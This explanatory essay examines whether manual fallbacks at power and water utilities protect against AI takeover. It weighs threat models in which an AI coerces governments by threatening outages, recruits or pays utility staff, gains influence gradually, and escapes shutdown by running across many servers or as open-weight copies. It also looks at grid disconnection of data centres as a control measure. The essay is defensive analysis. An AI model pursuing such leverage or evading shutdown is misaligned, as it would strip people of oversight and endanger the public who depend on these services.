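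Brief disruptions have happened many times, but long outages caused by hackers are much rarer. In the publicly known cases, crews could usually find a way to keep supplying people. A lasting nationwide outage would probably involve a lot of broken equipment or a shortage of people who could run what still worked.

Coercion is harder to judge because a threat can work even if the attacker never carries it out. Colonial Pipeline paid its attackers about $4.4 million in 2021, even though they hadn't taken control of the pipeline. A company paying criminals is very far from a government giving up power, but the case shows that people may give in while they still have other options.

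A manual fallback makes a threatened outage less frightening. If an attacker threatens to cut off a city's water for 30 days but crews can restore it in two, the outage is more than 90 percent shorter. The harm probably falls by even more, since the later weeks of an outage are usually worse than the first days. But the fallback only weakens the threat if the people receiving it know that crews can restore service. A government that has never seen a test might give in to a threat that its utilities could have handled.

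Permanent control is much harder to get from a utility alone. To hold a substation indefinitely, an AI would have to keep out everyone who has a key and a reason to go in. It would need weapons, robots or human allies, or it would have to convince people not to intervene. An AI with that much power might be able to take over without the substation. The third premise therefore depends mostly on things outside the utility, and this seems to be the weakest point in the argument.

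Carlsmith also finds it plausible that AI systems could fail by "seizing control of infrastructure" in incidents that people eventually contain and correct. He notes that people have some advantages in a conflict with AI, such as infrastructure designed mainly for human use. But he also considers cases in which people share power with an AI because they can't remove it or aren't willing to make the sacrifices needed to do so. He doubts that this would be stable.

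An AI might not need to control utilities permanently to take over. A few weeks of leverage might be enough to obtain something that lasts, such as control of weapons or a change in the law. This possibility makes the speed of manual recovery more important. A complete threat model would also have to explain why people couldn't reverse those gains after they got the utilities back.

### What hand controls can't fix

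Manual fallback limits how long a failure lasts and how far it spreads. A power company that restores supply by hand helps the water company whose pumps depend on it and the hospital that needs both power and water. But manual operation can't repair physical damage, such as a large transformer that has burned out. Relief valves, independent trips and other physical limits are more useful against this kind of harm because they can act before anyone notices a problem.

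Hand controls also depend on the judgment of the person using them, and a crew that has received a false reading or a false order may make matters worse. Switching crews repeat orders back, which catches a misheard order but not one from an impostor. Independent gauges and an agreed way to confirm who is giving orders would help.

Staff may also trust an AI that has given good advice for years. The AI Governance Tracker summary of the International AI Safety Report mentions evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias. An operator with a working manual switch might therefore choose not to use it. The independent jar tests and gauge readings that keep staff in practice also give them regular chances to discover if the AI is wrong.

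Carlsmith lists payment, promises, persuasion and coercion as ways an AI might get people to work for it. If a utility's own employees were helping the AI, more hand controls would give them more ways to do so. Utilities already face this problem with human attackers, and they deal with it by limiting who can enter a site and involving more than one person in important switching. Those precautions don't help much if the instruction comes from the top of the company.

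Political routes to takeover are even harder to counter with manual override. Suppose a government lawfully gives an AI broad authority over the power system because it runs the system well. Crews could still open breakers by hand, but they would be breaking the law, and most customers might object to losing a reliable supply. Kulveit and colleagues describe this kind of threat, in which people keep the physical ability to intervene but gradually lose the authority, information or motive to do so.

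A well-practised manual fallback might slow this process a little. If staff know how to run a plant without AI, a government that wants to remove the AI has a workable alternative, and its opponents can't truthfully claim that removing it would cause blackouts. This benefit would be lost if the government decided that paying for the practice was wasteful.

### AI needs electricity and people too

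One objection to takeover through utilities is that AI runs on electricity. A nationwide blackout would also shut down the country's data centres, unless they had their own supply. Most large data centres have batteries and diesel generators, often with a day or two of fuel. A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so a data centre drawing 100 megawatts would need about 25,000 litres an hour. A 35,000-litre tanker truck would have to arrive about every hour and a half, and people would have to produce, load and deliver the fuel.

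Chips, cooling pumps and network equipment also fail, and someone has to replace them. New chips come from factories that cost billions of dollars and depend on water, power and many suppliers. An AI that depended on all this would damage itself badly by destroying the society that maintains it. An AI built on anything like today's hardware would therefore have a strong reason not to deliberately cause a lasting collapse of the utilities.

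An AI's dependence on electricity is a much weaker argument against coercion, because someone who makes a threat hopes not to carry it out, and a threat to one region doesn't endanger data centres in another. This dependence also doesn't protect against an AI that damages utilities by mistake, or one that doesn't plan far enough ahead to care about its own power supply.

An AI's dependence on people may also shrink. Carlsmith considers general-purpose robots and flexible automated factories especially important, because an AI that controlled them could build and do much more without human help. Utilities and manufacturers have good commercial reasons to develop such machines. The inspection robots now entering substations are far from able to maintain a power grid, let alone a chip industry, so an AI would still need people today, but that may not be a permanent protection.

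Even before robots could do the work, an AI might pay people to keep doing it. This would be the easiest way to meet its needs, and the people might not know or mind who was paying. Because an AI needs electricity, it has a reason to keep the grid working and to gain influence over it. This fits better with a slow loss of human control than with a sudden blackout, and during a slow loss of control no outage would prompt anyone to send out a crew.

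### Cutting the power to a data centre

The same dependence gives people a possible way to stop an AI, so the manual fallback is a means of control over AI as well as a defence against it. A data centre receives its electricity through breakers and switches like any other large customer, and a grid operator can have a crew disconnect it. This works even if the AI company's own shutdown software has failed or nobody trusts it.

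Cutting off a data centre's grid supply would work best early on, while the suspect AI was running in one known place. Backup generators would keep the site going for a while, so people would also have to stop those, ideally with help from the data centre's staff. A crew outside the fence can cut off the grid supply but can't be sure that the computers inside have stopped.

Manual shutdown works much less well once an AI is running in many places. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that companies can turn off individual servers, but advanced AI runs across many computers and there is "no single plug to pull". Companies are therefore developing several layers of protection that detect suspicious behaviour, stop AI agents and shut down the resources they use. Some of the servers may also be in another country, whose government might not agree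 that there is an emergency.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to switch off. A developer can't recall copies of a model it has released, and cutting power to its data centre wouldn't stop a copy running elsewhere. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

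A government facing an AI that had spread around the world might consider more drastic measures. In a paper for RAND, Vermeer examined three that the United States could in theory carry out alone and at short notice. One is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion that can damage electronics and power grids over a very large area. The others are shutting down the global internet and using specialised AI tools against the rogue AI. He deliberately left out more local measures, which would include disconnecting particular data centres.

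The first two options would also hurt the people they were meant to protect, partly through their utilities. A country would suffer much less from an internet shutdown if its power and water companies had prepared for isolation, as CISA advises, and could run without the internet. A good manual fallback could therefore help people act earlier against a rogue AI, when they might otherwise hesitate because of the harm a shutdown would do. An electromagnetic pulse is different because it could damage the grid equipment that crews would be trying to operate.

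To cut power to the right data centre, people have to know which AI is responsible and where it is running. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, participants playing senior US officials had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the source emerged as a key need because it would shape how other countries responded. Restoring a utility by hand depends less on knowing who caused the failure. Staff at the Polish heating plant blamed a contractor, and their repair still worked.

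A wrong decision to disconnect could do serious harm, because hospitals, banks, emergency services and even the power company itself may rely on computers in the same data centre as the suspect AI. Utilities could find out in advance which of their own systems would stop, using the same survey of outside connections that CISA recommends for isolation. Governments could decide who has the authority to order a disconnection and what evidence they need. Most published advice on loss of control, however, concentrates on earlier measures. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends better protection for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and a stronger safety culture among developers.

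Waiting for certainty would also be risky. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology uses a five-level scale whose top level is where corrective measures no longer work. A power cut is more likely to help at the lower levels, when the evidence is weaker and a company can more easily argue that the alarm is false. If data-centre owners and the grid operator had practised a disconnection together, they would at least know how long it takes and what else it switches off.
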